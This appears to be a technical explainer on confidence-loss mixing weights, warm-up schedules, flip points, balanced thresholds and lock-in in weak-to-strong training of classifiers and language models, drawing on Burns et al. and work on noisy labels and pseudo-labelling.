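# Warm-up and ramp schedules for the confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

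## The confidence loss and its warm-up

In weak-to-strong training, a strong machine-learning model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the supervisor), including the labels that are wrong. Researchers study this as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The student may improve on its supervisor rather than merely copy it, because a strong pretrained model has often learned a good deal about a task before fine-tuning. It may therefore learn the intended task without reproducing all of the supervisor's mistakes.

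The confidence loss is a training objective that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's. The weight on this loss usually starts at zero and rises during training, and this rise is called the warm-up.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced both the setup and the loss in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family and converted each of 22 text-classification datasets into a yes/no task. They split the training data in half, trained the supervisor on correct labels for the first half, and then used it to make predictions on the second. Each prediction is a weak label, a probability p that the example belongs to class 1, so 0.9 is a confident yes and 0.45 is a hesitant no. The student then trained on the second half using only these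 weak labels.

To judge the result, they also fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels. This ceiling model gives an idea of what the student could have done with good supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and its ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

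In one of the paper's side experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a classifier built on a much stronger vision model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images, the student on 64.2% and the ceiling model on 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. A student built on a smaller vision model reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. A gain of a few points can produce a high PGR when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow.

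Computing a PGR requires correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the setup imitates. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues still used PGR to score AI agents that searched for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who tuned four earlier methods. However, one of the agents' best methods gave no gain beyond noise on a production model, so a method with a high PGR on a small testbed may not help much in other settings.

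### One loss, written two ways

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from its target. If f is the student's probability for class 1 and y is the target, the penalty is

CE(f, y) = −[ y · log f + (1 − y) · log(1 − f) ]

The loss is lowest when f equals y, so a student that minimised it perfectly on weak labels would reproduce its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

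The confidence loss brings in a second target, the own label, which is the student's current prediction turned into a hard 0 or 1. Call it z. Burns and colleagues first write the loss as a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, p) + α · CE(f, z)

Here α is the mixing weight, the share of the training target that comes from the own label. They then rewrite the loss as a single cross-entropy to a mixed target:

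L = CE(f, (1 − α) · p + α · z)

The weighted sum of the two cross-entropies equals the cross-entropy with the mixed target because the target enters the cross-entropy only as a multiplier on the two logarithms. In the expanded sum, log f has the coefficient (1 − α)p + αz, and log(1 − f) has the coefficient (1 − α)(1 − p) + α(1 − z), which simplifies to 1 − [(1 − α)p + αz]. The mixed target gives the same coefficients.

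The mixed form makes it easier to see what a schedule does. Suppose the supervisor gives an example 0.30 and the student's own label for it is 1. The target is 0.30 at α = 0 and 0.44 at α = 0.2. It keeps rising with α until it crosses one half, at what is called the flip point, and then favors the student's label over the weak label. The flip point depends on how sure the supervisor was.

The own label acts as a constant during training. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the code release that accompanied OpenAI's paper, no gradient flows through the own label, so each update moves the prediction towards the label without accounting for how the label might change. The gradient at the student's raw output, before the conversion to a probability, is then f minus the mixed target. The label is also hard, which means the student's prediction is rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding 0.7 up to 1,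 for example, creates a push towards confidence. If the target were the unrounded prediction, held constant in the same way, the second term would have no gradient, since f minus f is zero.

### How the student gets its own labels

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the examples fall above it, instead of always rounding at 0.5. Examples above the threshold get an own label of 1, and the rest get 0. The invented batch of six below shows the difference between the two methods, with the mixing weight at 0.5.

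| Example | Student's prediction | Weak label | Own label, cut at 0.5 | Own label, balanced cut | Mixed target, balanced cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| E | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| F | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

The student leans towards class 1 on five of the six examples. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would set the student's own label to 1 for all five and reinforce that lean. The balanced threshold falls between 0.66 and 0.74, which leaves three examples on each side. The labels then depend only on the ranking of the predictions, so overrating class 1 on every example doesn't change them as long as the ranking stays the same.

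In example D, the student and supervisor both lean towards class 1, yet the target is 0.275, which leans well towards the other class. This correction is right if the batch contains three examples of each class, but it may be wrong otherwise. The threshold builds into training the prior that half of every batch belongs to class 1. Burns and colleagues had roughly balanced their datasets, so this holds on average, but individual batches vary. In random batches of 32, the size they used for the language tasks, the number of class 1 examples differs from 16 by a little over 2 on average. The threshold would therefore give wrong labels to about 7% of examples even if the student ranked every example perfectly.

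Burns and colleagues found that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, with a significant improvement in a few settings. They also mention negative results with confidence losses when they left out balancing or when the classes were very uneven. With uneven classes, they say, the share of own labels equal to 1 should come from the supervisor's predictions. OpenAI's released code does this by matching the share to the average weak label in the batch. In the table that average is 0.5, so nothing would change. If it were one third, only A and B would receive a 1.

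EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on openly available models, processed one example at a time and had no batch to split, so it used the median of the student's latest 32 predictions as the threshold. This is similar to the original method, though the predictions come from different inputs and, when the window spans an update, from slightly different versions of the student.

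### What a schedule contains

Over the first 20% of training, Burns and colleagues raise the mixing weight linearly from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for all others.

That sentence settles several choices at once, and it helps to pull them apart. A schedule may open with a hold, a stretch in which the mixing weight is exactly zero and the student learns from weak labels alone. Then comes the ramp, in which the weight rises from zero. The ramp has a length and also a shape, since the weight can climb in a straight line, slowly at first, or in a jump. The value at which it stops is the final weight, α_max. If s is the fraction of training completed, h the length of the hold and r the length of the ramp, a linear schedule is

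α(s) = 0 for s < h

α(s) = α_max · (s − h) / r for h ≤ s < h + r

α(s) = α_max from then on

In the published recipe, r is 0.2 and h is 0, so the weight starts rising immediately. For the largest students, it reaches about 0.19 at 5% of training and 0.375 at 10%. The language-task students trained for two passes over the data, so the ramp, which takes up the first 20% of training, ends 40% of the way through the first pass. The mixing weight is at its final value when the student first trains on the remaining 60% of the examples, so the student never trains on them with the weak label alone.

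A useful summary of any schedule is its average weight, the mean of α over the whole of training. For a linear ramp this is α_max · (1 − h − r/2), which gives 0.675 for the largest students in the published recipe and 0.45 for the others. However, schedules with different shapes can have nearly the same average, as the released code shows. Its default final weight is 0.5 and its default warm-up covers the first 10% of training. During the warm-up, the code multiplies the final weight by the fraction of training completed, without dividing by the length of the warm-up. The mixing weight therefore rises from 0 to only 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5. This is nearly a hold followed by a step, yet the average weight is 0.4525, almost identical to the 0.45 of the paper's linear ramp. Anyone who runs the defaults is therefore testing a different schedule from the paper's, though OpenAI does warn in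 the accompanying notes that the settings differ.

Later work has not settled on one schedule either. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes α as a fixed weight, usually 0.5, with no ramp, so the student's own labels make up half the target from the first step. The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) treat ramp length and final weight as separate settings, with final weights of 0.5 and 0.75 and linear ramps over the first 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. When the ramp lasts the whole run, the weight reaches its final value only as training ends, and its average is half that value. Two studies that both report α = 0.5 can therefore give the student's own labels very different amounts of influence.

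The ideas behind the confidence loss and its warm-up are older than weak-to-strong training. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained networks on their own hard predictions for unlabelled data, keeping the weight on this loss at zero for a time and then raising it linearly. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, mixed given labels with the network's current predictions to cope with labelling errors. They started from a network already trained on the labels alone, which amounts to holding the predictions' weight at zero, and then kept that weight constant. They suggested a time-dependent weight as future work.

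### Correcting the supervisor without locking in mistakes

Reed and colleagues also warned that a learner too sceptical of its labels could end up as a "delusional agent". A label the student produces itself contains no information about the correct answer beyond what the student already has, so the loss reinforces right and wrong predictions alike. It helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor on the examples where they disagree when the student's predictions start to count. Burns and colleagues evidently met that condition in some settings, since the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with their smallest supervisor and largest student.

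If the weight on the confidence loss rises late, the student trains longer on weak labels alone and may learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors, which is weak-label overfitting. Its own labels will then repeat those errors and correct little. If the weight rises early, the student's own labels come from a model that has barely begun to learn the task. An early wrong prediction can then persist because it has become the student's own training target, a failure known as lock-in or confirmation bias. In either case, a higher final weight makes the student's own labels count more, which can help it correct the supervisor's errors but can also entrench its own.

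In example B in the table, the mixed target can help or hurt the student depending on the correct answer, which does not affect the loss. The weak label is 0.30, the student's own label is 1 and the mixed target is 0.65. If the correct answer is class 1, the target corrects the supervisor's mistake. If it is class 0, the target preserves the student's mistake, because it lowers the prediction from 0.81 only to 0.65, which still favours class 1. The weak label alone would have pulled the prediction towards 0.30, and so towards the right answer.

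## What the final weight lets the student overrule

In example B, a mixing weight of 0.5 put the target on the student's side of one half even though the supervisor's label was on the other side. The mixing weight above which this happens is the flip point, and a short calculation gives it for any weak label.

### The flip point

Let u be the student's raw output, or logit, which the logistic function turns into the probability f. Let m be the mixed target, (1 − α)p + αz. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to f is (f − m) / [f(1 − f)], and the derivative of f with respect to u is f(1 − f). Multiplying them gives the gradient on the logit:

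∂L/∂u = f − m = (1 − α)(f − p) + α(f − z)

Training moves u against this gradient, so f falls when it is above the target and rises when it is below. The right-hand side splits the gradient into two terms, one pulling f towards the weak label with weight 1 − α and the other pulling it towards the student's own label with weight α.

Now suppose the weak label p is below 0.5 and the student's own label is 1. The target is (1 − α)p + α, which exceeds 0.5 only when

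α > (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the flip point. If the supervisor leans towards class 1 and the student's own label is 0, the same steps give (p − 0.5) / p. In both cases the flip point is 1 − 1/(2c), where c is the supervisor's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it favours.

The table shows flip points for four weak labels and the target that each of three final weights produces when the student's own label is 1.

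| Weak label p | Flip point | Target at α = 0.2 | Target at α = 0.5 | Target at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.525 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With a final weight of 0.2, the student can overrule the supervisor only if the supervisor gives its own answer a probability below 62.5%. With a final weight of 0.5, the student can overrule any supervisor that is less than fully certain, but only barely if the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability of 0.05. If that probability is 0, a weight of 0.5 produces a tie, while a weight of 0.75 still lets the student overrule the supervisor. The difference between the published recipe's two final weights, 0.5 and 0.75, therefore matters most when the supervisor is confident and wrong.

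A student can overrule its supervisor and still lose confidence. If the student is at 0.95, the weak label is 0 and α is 0.75, the target is 0.75, so the student's prediction falls to 0.75 but its answer stays the same. When α is below the flip point, the answer changes too. With a weak label of 0.2 and α at 0.2, the target is 0.36, and the prediction falls below one half. If the student's own label switches at 0.5, it then becomes 0 and the target drops to 0.16, which ends the disagreement. The final weight therefore determines which disagreements can last, whether or not the student is right.

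If the weak labels are hard, so that p is always 0 or 1, every flip point is 0.5. The target then favours the student over the supervisor whenever the final weight is above 0.5 and never when it is below. The soft labels that Burns and colleagues used on language tasks make the effect gradual. As the weight rises during a ramp, the student can overrule low-confidence weak labels first and high-confidence ones later.

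### Why the own label has to be hard

The student can keep disagreeing with its supervisor only because its own label is rounded. An unrounded label would contribute no gradient, so the weak label would supply all of it, and a weight of 0.75 would just make the student approach its supervisor's answer at a quarter of the speed.

Burns and colleagues also tried a loss whose target is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. For a student at 0.9 and a weak label of 0.2, this target is 0.69, which favours the student's answer. But because the target is below 0.9, the student's prediction falls, and the target falls with it. When the student reaches 0.7, the target is 0.37. In preliminary experiments, this loss beat ordinary fine-tuning on two language tasks but performed poorly compared with the main confidence loss. We would expect this result if much of the gain comes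 from disagreements that last, although the comparison does not rule out other causes.

Unrounded predictions have a further drawback when many labels are wrong. In *ProSelfLC*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) trained image and protein classifiers on noisy labels and found that, under heavy noise, the networks were much less confident than accurate before they started to fit the errors. An unrounded prediction of 0.6 would need a weight above 0.83 to outweigh a fully certain label of 0, while a rounded one needs only a little over 0.5. Wang and colleagues sharpened the predictions before mixing them with the labels, and rounding is the extreme form of sharpening.

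### Examples that share parameters

The flip point describes an example in isolation, but all examples share the student's parameters, so training on one changes the predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, sets out a formula for this effect that it credits to Ren and Sutherland. For a student with a single logit, one small training step on example x changes the logit of another example x′ by roughly

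Δu(x′) ≈ −η · K(x′, x) · (f(x) − m(x))

Here η is the learning rate, and K measures how much a parameter change that raises the logit of x also raises the logit of x′. The last factor is the gradient derived above. If K is large and positive, an update that moves the logit of x also moves the logit of x′ in the same direction.

When questions are similar, the student can overrule a supervisor's error even at a mixing weight of zero. Suppose twenty questions are so alike that the student gives them all the same prediction. The correct answer to each is 1, and the supervisor is fully certain on every question but wrong on one. With no confidence loss, the pushes from the supervisor's labels cancel when the student's prediction equals their average, 0.95. The student therefore favors the correct answer on all twenty questions, including the one the supervisor got wrong.

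If the correct label is 1 for twenty questions that the student treats alike, and the supervisor is wrong on fourteen of them, the average weak label is 0.30. A student that labels every question 1 then needs a mixing weight above 0.29, the flip point for that average, to keep its answer. The student may therefore be able to overrule scattered errors without the confidence loss, but it can need a much larger mixing weight to overrule systematic ones.

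Burns and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they trained simple classifiers, without the confidence loss, on features taken from a language model. With randomly flipped labels, the student became substantially more accurate than its training labels. But it hardly improved on a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, because it could reproduce that supervisor's errors exactly.

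They also fine-tuned language models on sets of weak labels with equal accuracy but different errors. When they put the errors on the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern, the students learned them much faster than a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, the students often kept improving throughout training.

In an extreme version of the test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by stating the supervisor's answer in every prompt. Average PGR was then 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the unmodified tasks. The loss still produced real gains on several tasks, but the average gain almost disappeared. A high final weight can preserve the student's disagreements with its supervisor only if there are any, and a student that quickly learns to copy the supervisor produces labels that match the weak ones.

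### How often students reject the supervisor's mistakes

To see what the confidence loss did in practice, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. They measured it separately for inputs the supervisor got right and inputs it got wrong.

Call the supervisor's accuracy a. Let r be the rate at which the student agrees with the supervisor's correct answers, and w the rate at which it agrees with the mistakes. On a yes/no task, a student that rejects a wrong answer must give the right one, so

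student accuracy − a = (1 − a)(1 − w) − a(1 − r)

The first term counts the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects, and the second counts the correct answers that it spoils. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its mistakes. The student's accuracy is then 78.5%. If only its agreement with the mistakes changes, falling to 40%, accuracy rises to 84.5%. But each one-point fall in agreement with the correct answers lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, while the same fall on the mistakes raises it by only 0.3, so extra disagreement helps only if it falls mostly on the mistakes.

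With ordinary fine-tuning, the students' overall agreement with the supervisor was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, which means the students were copying some of its errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement significantly, mostly on inputs the supervisor got wrong, which is the selective pattern the formula requires.

In a few settings where the loss worked best, students agreed with their supervisors less often than they were correct. On a yes/no task, this can happen only if w is below one half, so these students rejected more than half of their supervisors' mistakes.

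The result is good evidence that the loss helps students reject errors. It was measured on test inputs, which had no training targets, so the effect must have spread through the shared parameters. The result is weaker evidence about the final weight, because it compares ordinary fine-tuning with the full published recipe, in which only the largest students had the higher final weight. Larger students also copied fewer errors under ordinary fine-tuning, so the measurements do not show how much the higher weight added. A student that knows little more than its supervisor has less to gain from overruling it, and for smaller students the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

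### Small batches and a weight of 0.2

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the student less influence in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, setting the mixing weight to a constant 0.2. They trained GPT-2 students on 4,000 weakly labelled pairs of chatbot replies, in batches of 16, to pick the more harmless reply in each pair. They wanted the supervisor's labels to dominate because they expected the confidence loss to cause randomness and instability within such small batches.

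A balanced threshold is one likely source of that instability, because it makes an example's own label depend on the other examples in its batch. If an example ranks at the 45th percentile of the student's predictions over the whole dataset, its own label should be 0. But in random batches of 16, it lands in the upper half and gets a 1 about 35% of the time. This falls to about 29% in batches of 32 and 5% in batches of 256.

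Chance imbalances between the classes also make more of the student's own labels wrong, about 10% in batches of 16 compared with about 7% in batches of 32. This error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes a batch four times as large.

When the student's own label switches between 0 and 1, the target jumps by exactly α. A weight of 0.2 limits the jump to 0.2, compared with 0.75 for the largest students in the published recipe. Over many passes through the data, the jumps would partly average out, but Yao and colleagues trained for a single pass, so each example got one own label and kept whatever error it contained. The low weight is a reasonable response to this, but it prevents the student from overruling the supervisor on any example where the supervisor is more than 62.5% sure.

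With this setting, Yao and colleagues found that the confidence loss improved the students only modestly. The low weight may be part of the reason, but their models and task also differed from those on which the loss had produced its largest gains. Burns and colleagues had found weak-to-strong training difficult on this general kind of preference data, where ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

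Yao and colleagues got consistently better results by keeping the weight at 0.2 and changing the supervisor's part of the loss. They replaced the usual cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the two models: it averages the logarithm of the supervisor's probabilities, using the student's probabilities as weights. Its gradient on the student's logit is

f(1 − f) · log[(1 − p) / p]

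For a student at 0.95 and a weak label of 0.2, reverse cross-entropy gives a gradient of about 0.07 on the student's logit, whereas ordinary cross-entropy gives 0.75 (both before the factor of 1 − α). The pull towards the weak label nearly vanishes once the student is confident. Reverse cross-entropy can therefore help the student hold on to a confident disagreement for longer without a high mixing weight, but it also preserves mistaken confidence equally well.

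### Where the low weights came from

A weight of 0.2 also has a precedent in research on noisy labels. Reed and colleagues tested two forms of a method called bootstrapping. The hard form mixes the network's rounded prediction into the given label, as the confidence loss does, and the soft form mixes in the probabilities themselves. They reported that the hard form worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the given label, which leaves 0.2 for the network's prediction, and the soft form with 0.95, which leaves 0.05. These values came from experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which they swapped some of the labels according to a fixed pattern.

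Because the given labels in these experiments were hard, the flip point was 0.5, and neither weight came near it. The target therefore favoured the given label on every example, even when that label was wrong. Hard bootstrapping still helped considerably on MNIST, while the soft form was only slightly better overall than ordinary training. In recognising emotions from photographs of faces, the hard form reached 86.8% accuracy, the soft form 85.6% and ordinary training 85.3%. Shared parameters may explain the gains at such low weights, since a network trained on many correctly labelled sevens may need only a little extra support to resist the occasional wrong label.

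Later tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, were less encouraging. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained networks with 50% label noise. Accuracy peaked at 84.8% both with ordinary training and with hard bootstrapping at a weight of 0.2. By the end of training, it had fallen to 55.9% with ordinary training and 56.4% with bootstrapping, so bootstrapping did little to stop the networks from learning the wrong labels. Arazo and colleagues argue that a small fixed weight limits how far the loss can correct a wrong label, as the flip point implies.

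Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise*, found bootstrapping slightly worse than ordinary training on the same dataset, at 79.2% against 81.3% when half the labels were noisy. They trained for 300 passes over the data, long enough for a network to memorise individual labels. Once it does, neighbouring examples do little to prevent errors, and the network will usually learn the wrong class if the target gives that class 0.8. Weak-to-strong students typically train for only one or two passes, so the errors they pick up are more likely to be patterns that many examples share. Zhou and colleagues also found that the best weight changed with the proportion of wrong labels, which nobody can measure directly without correct labels.

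## How early mistakes become permanent

Once the mixing weight passes an example's flip point, the student can keep contradicting the supervisor for the rest of training. It can therefore correct the supervisor's error or make its own mistake permanent, depending largely on what it predicts when the weight crosses that point.

### Two answers that sustain themselves

Take an example whose weak label p is below 0.5, and suppose for now that the own label is 1 whenever the student's prediction exceeds 0.5. If the own label is 0, the target is (1 − α)p, which is below 0.5 at every mixing weight α, so training keeps the prediction below 0.5 and the own label stays 0. If the own label is 1, the target exceeds 0.5 only when α is above the flip point. In that case, training keeps the prediction above 0.5 and the own label stays 1.

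Below the flip point, the example's only stable outcome is therefore agreement with the weak label. Above it, contradicting the label is also stable, because a prediction moves towards the target on its own side of one half and stays on that side unless updates from other examples push it across.

Before the crossing, the target always favours the weak label, and a student trained for long enough on an isolated example would agree with the supervisor. A student can still disagree at the crossing, because training on related examples may have led it to a better answer, or because the weight may have risen before training on the weak label could change a bad one. The loss reinforces the student's answer in both cases.

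A student is locked in on an example when three conditions hold: its answer is wrong, the mixed target favours that answer, and the weak label alone would pull the student to the right answer. The third condition excludes mistakes that the student shares with its supervisor, because it would keep those even without the confidence loss.

In this invented example, the student must mark two statements true (1) or false (0). "Sound travels faster in water than in air" is true, and "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false. The supervisor gives each a 0.20 probability of being true, so it is wrong about sound and right about the wall. The flip point is a weight of 0.375, which the published schedule for the largest students reaches 10% of the way through training. The student starts at 0.70 on both statements, and the weak labels have pulled it down to 0.55 by then. The table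 shows where the student ends up at the final weight of 0.75, and where it would have ended up if it had fallen to 0.45 instead.

| Prediction at the crossing | Final target | Sound in water (correct answer 1) | Wall from the Moon (correct answer 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.80 | Corrects the supervisor | Locks in its own mistake |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | Copies the supervisor's mistake | Fixes its own mistake |

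A difference of 0.10 at the crossing grows to 0.75 by the end. On the statement about the wall, the locked-in student ends up more confident in its mistake than when it started, even though the supervisor was right throughout. A later crossing would have corrected this answer but made the one about sound wrong.

Lock-in also varies in strength. If updates on related examples push the locked-in prediction down to just above one half, the gradient pulls it back up with a strength equal to the target minus one half. For a weak label of 0.20, that strength is 0.30 at a weight of 0.75 but only 0.10 at a weight of 0.5. Related examples can therefore undo a student's mistake much more easily at the lower final weight, but they can undo a good correction just as easily.

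### Lock-in, weak-label overfitting and collapse

Lock-in is easy to confuse with weak-label overfitting, since both leave the student with wrong answers that training does not remove. In lock-in, the student keeps its own errors despite correct labels from the supervisor, rather than learning the supervisor's errors as it does in overfitting.

Agreement rates separate the two. In the notation used earlier,

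student error = (1 − a)w + a(1 − r)

Weak-label overfitting raises w, the student's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, and lock-in lowers r, the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers. In the earlier example, the student has 78.5% accuracy, with 18 points of error from copied mistakes and 3.5 from its own. Lock-in can explain at most those 3.5 points, because some of the student's own mistakes may have other causes.

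Burns and colleagues found clear signs of overfitting. On the language tasks, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, using correct labels instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The loss therefore removed much of the problem. Widespread lock-in would have lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers, but agreement fell mainly on the supervisor's mistakes, so lock-in was probably the smaller effect in the settings where the loss worked well. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. Lock-in is a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated its effect.

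In a collapse, the student gives nearly every example in a batch the same answer. Suppose the weak labels average 0.5, the student's own labels have a mixing weight of 0.75, and all its predictions are above 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.5 turns every prediction into a label of 1, so the average target is 0.875. Even an example with a weak label of 0.05 gets a target of 0.76, so the student can keep answering 1 to everything.

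The balanced threshold removes this pull. It sets half of the student's own labels to 0, whichever class the student favors overall, which brings the average target back to 0.5. But it doesn't prevent overfitting to the weak labels, because a student that has copied its supervisor will rank the examples in a batch the same way the supervisor does.

Splitting each batch at the median does not prevent lock-in either. A mistake sustains itself as long as the example stays in the wrong half of the ranking. If a batch has equally many examples of each class, every class 0 example in the upper half displaces a class 1 example into the lower half, so mistakes come in pairs. Examples near the middle may escape because their labels depend on the other examples in the batch, but those that the student ranks confidently and wrongly will usually get the same wrong label every time.

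Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, draws a similar line between single mistakes and collapse. Ding studied reinforcement learning in which a language model samples several answers to a problem and receives a reward for those that match the majority. With two possible answers and three samples, the average push on the model's logit is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is here the model's own probability for one of the answers. The push is zero at p = 0.5 and otherwise favours whichever answer is ahead. It peaks at about 0.096, near p = 0.79, and has fallen to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Each problem therefore moves towards its current majority answer and then freezes, whether or not that answer is right.

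Collapse also requires a parameter that moves all the answers together, such as an output bias. Every problem pushes on this parameter, so a small shared tendency toward one answer can grow. In Ding's model, the tendency grows while the answer probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once they are closer to 0 or 1. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small Transformer, collapse disappeared.

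Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the answers in each batch balanced, which is similar to the balanced threshold. It stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but the instability moved to another pattern that the problems shared, and accuracy still suffered. A student trained with the confidence loss could fail in the same way, for example by answering yes to long questions and no to short ones, which can produce a balanced batch of wrong labels.

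### The first training step

The student's own labels are least useful at the start of training, and the code Burns and colleagues released is an extreme case. Its classification head, which turns the student's internal representation of a text into two class scores, starts with all its weights at zero and no bias term. Both scores are therefore zero for every text, so every initial prediction is exactly 0.5.

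The balanced threshold, which is meant to keep the labels balanced, is a quantile of the batch's predictions. When every prediction is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.5. The code assigns class 0 to any example whose probability for class 0 is at or above the threshold, so the whole batch gets an own label of 0.

With a mixing weight of 0.5 at this step, the target would be half the weak label, and the gradient on the logit would be

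f − m = 0.5 − 0.5p = 0.25 + 0.5(0.5 − p)

The first term is the same push towards class 0 for every example. The second is the usual pull towards the weak label, at half strength. An example that the supervisor confidently puts in class 1 would produce no gradient, while one it confidently puts in class 0 would produce the full 0.5.

The damage can persist after the first update because the common push moves examples unequally, with the largest effect on those that most resemble the batch's average representation. A balanced threshold ignores any lean that all examples share, but it doesn't remove these differences. The predictions would no longer be the same, but the student's first ranking would partly reflect a resemblance that has nothing to do with the task. The student's next set of labels would come from that ranking.

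None of this happens in practice, because the mixing weight is zero at the first step. The student's first update and first real ranking therefore come from weak labels alone. In a run of 1,000 steps, the weight at the second step is only 0.0005. Some later work uses a constant weight of 0.5, which would remove this protection if combined with the same head.

In their experiments, Burns and colleagues instead initialized the head from the pretrained model's output weights for the tokens "0" and "1". This avoids the tie, but the first ranking then depends on how much more likely the model is to continue each text with "1" than with "0", before training has taught it what those digits mean in the task. That ranking could be uninformative or even backwards, so a low initial weight on the confidence loss is useful here too.

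### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where a network has correct labels for only some of its training data, met this problem well before weak-to-strong training. They call the network's predictions for the unlabelled data pseudo-labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues defined confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels and measured how much it harmed performance.

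In their main tests on CIFAR-10, Arazo and colleagues gave a network 500 or 4,000 correct labels and left the other images unlabelled. The network first trained on the labelled images for 10 passes. It then trained on all the images, using its own probabilities as pseudo-labels and updating them after each pass. Because the pseudo-labels were soft, they added a term that rewarded confident predictions. They also added a penalty for putting every image in the same class.

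They tested two remedies. The first, mixup, makes the network less confident by training it on blends of two images and their labels. The second puts at least 16 correctly labelled images in every batch of 100, where a random batch would contain about one if only 500 images had labels. The table gives the percentage of validation images the network misclassified.

| Training method | 500 correct labels | 4,000 correct labels |
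|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

With few correct labels, the network grew much more certain of its wrong predictions during training, and both remedies reduced that certainty. Preventing collapse isn't enough, since the error was 52% even with a penalty against predicting a single class for every input.

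The initial 10 passes on correct labels acted as a hold, and they did not prevent the problem either. Longer initial training on correct labels gave similar errors on CIFAR-10. A steady supply of correct labels helped much more, because it kept correcting the network after pseudo-labels were introduced. The closest equivalent in the confidence loss is the weak label, which makes up a share of 1 − α of every target but includes the supervisor's mistakes.

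*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and reports that better pseudo-labels in the initial stage improved the final result. This fits the two-outcome argument, in which a student's early answers determine which of its later answers can persist.

### Self-reinforcement in language models

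In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 passes. The only reward was the model's confidence in its own solutions. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on just three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the initial preference, whether or not it was correct.

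Training on one mistake did not always spread it to other problems. He and colleagues again trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems where its highest-reward solutions were mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. An update that entrenches one answer can evidently improve another, so the number of locked-in training examples would not be enough to predict a student's accuracy on new ones.

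He and colleagues found that, on a large dataset, rewarding majority answers initially worked as well as rewarding correct ones, but accuracy later fell while the model's agreement with itself kept rising. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports the same rise and fall and tests the cause. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels dropped steadily before performance collapsed, and masking the wrong labels kept training stable. This suggests that reinforced mistakes are the main cause, but masking requires correct answers, so it can't be used as a remedy where none are available.

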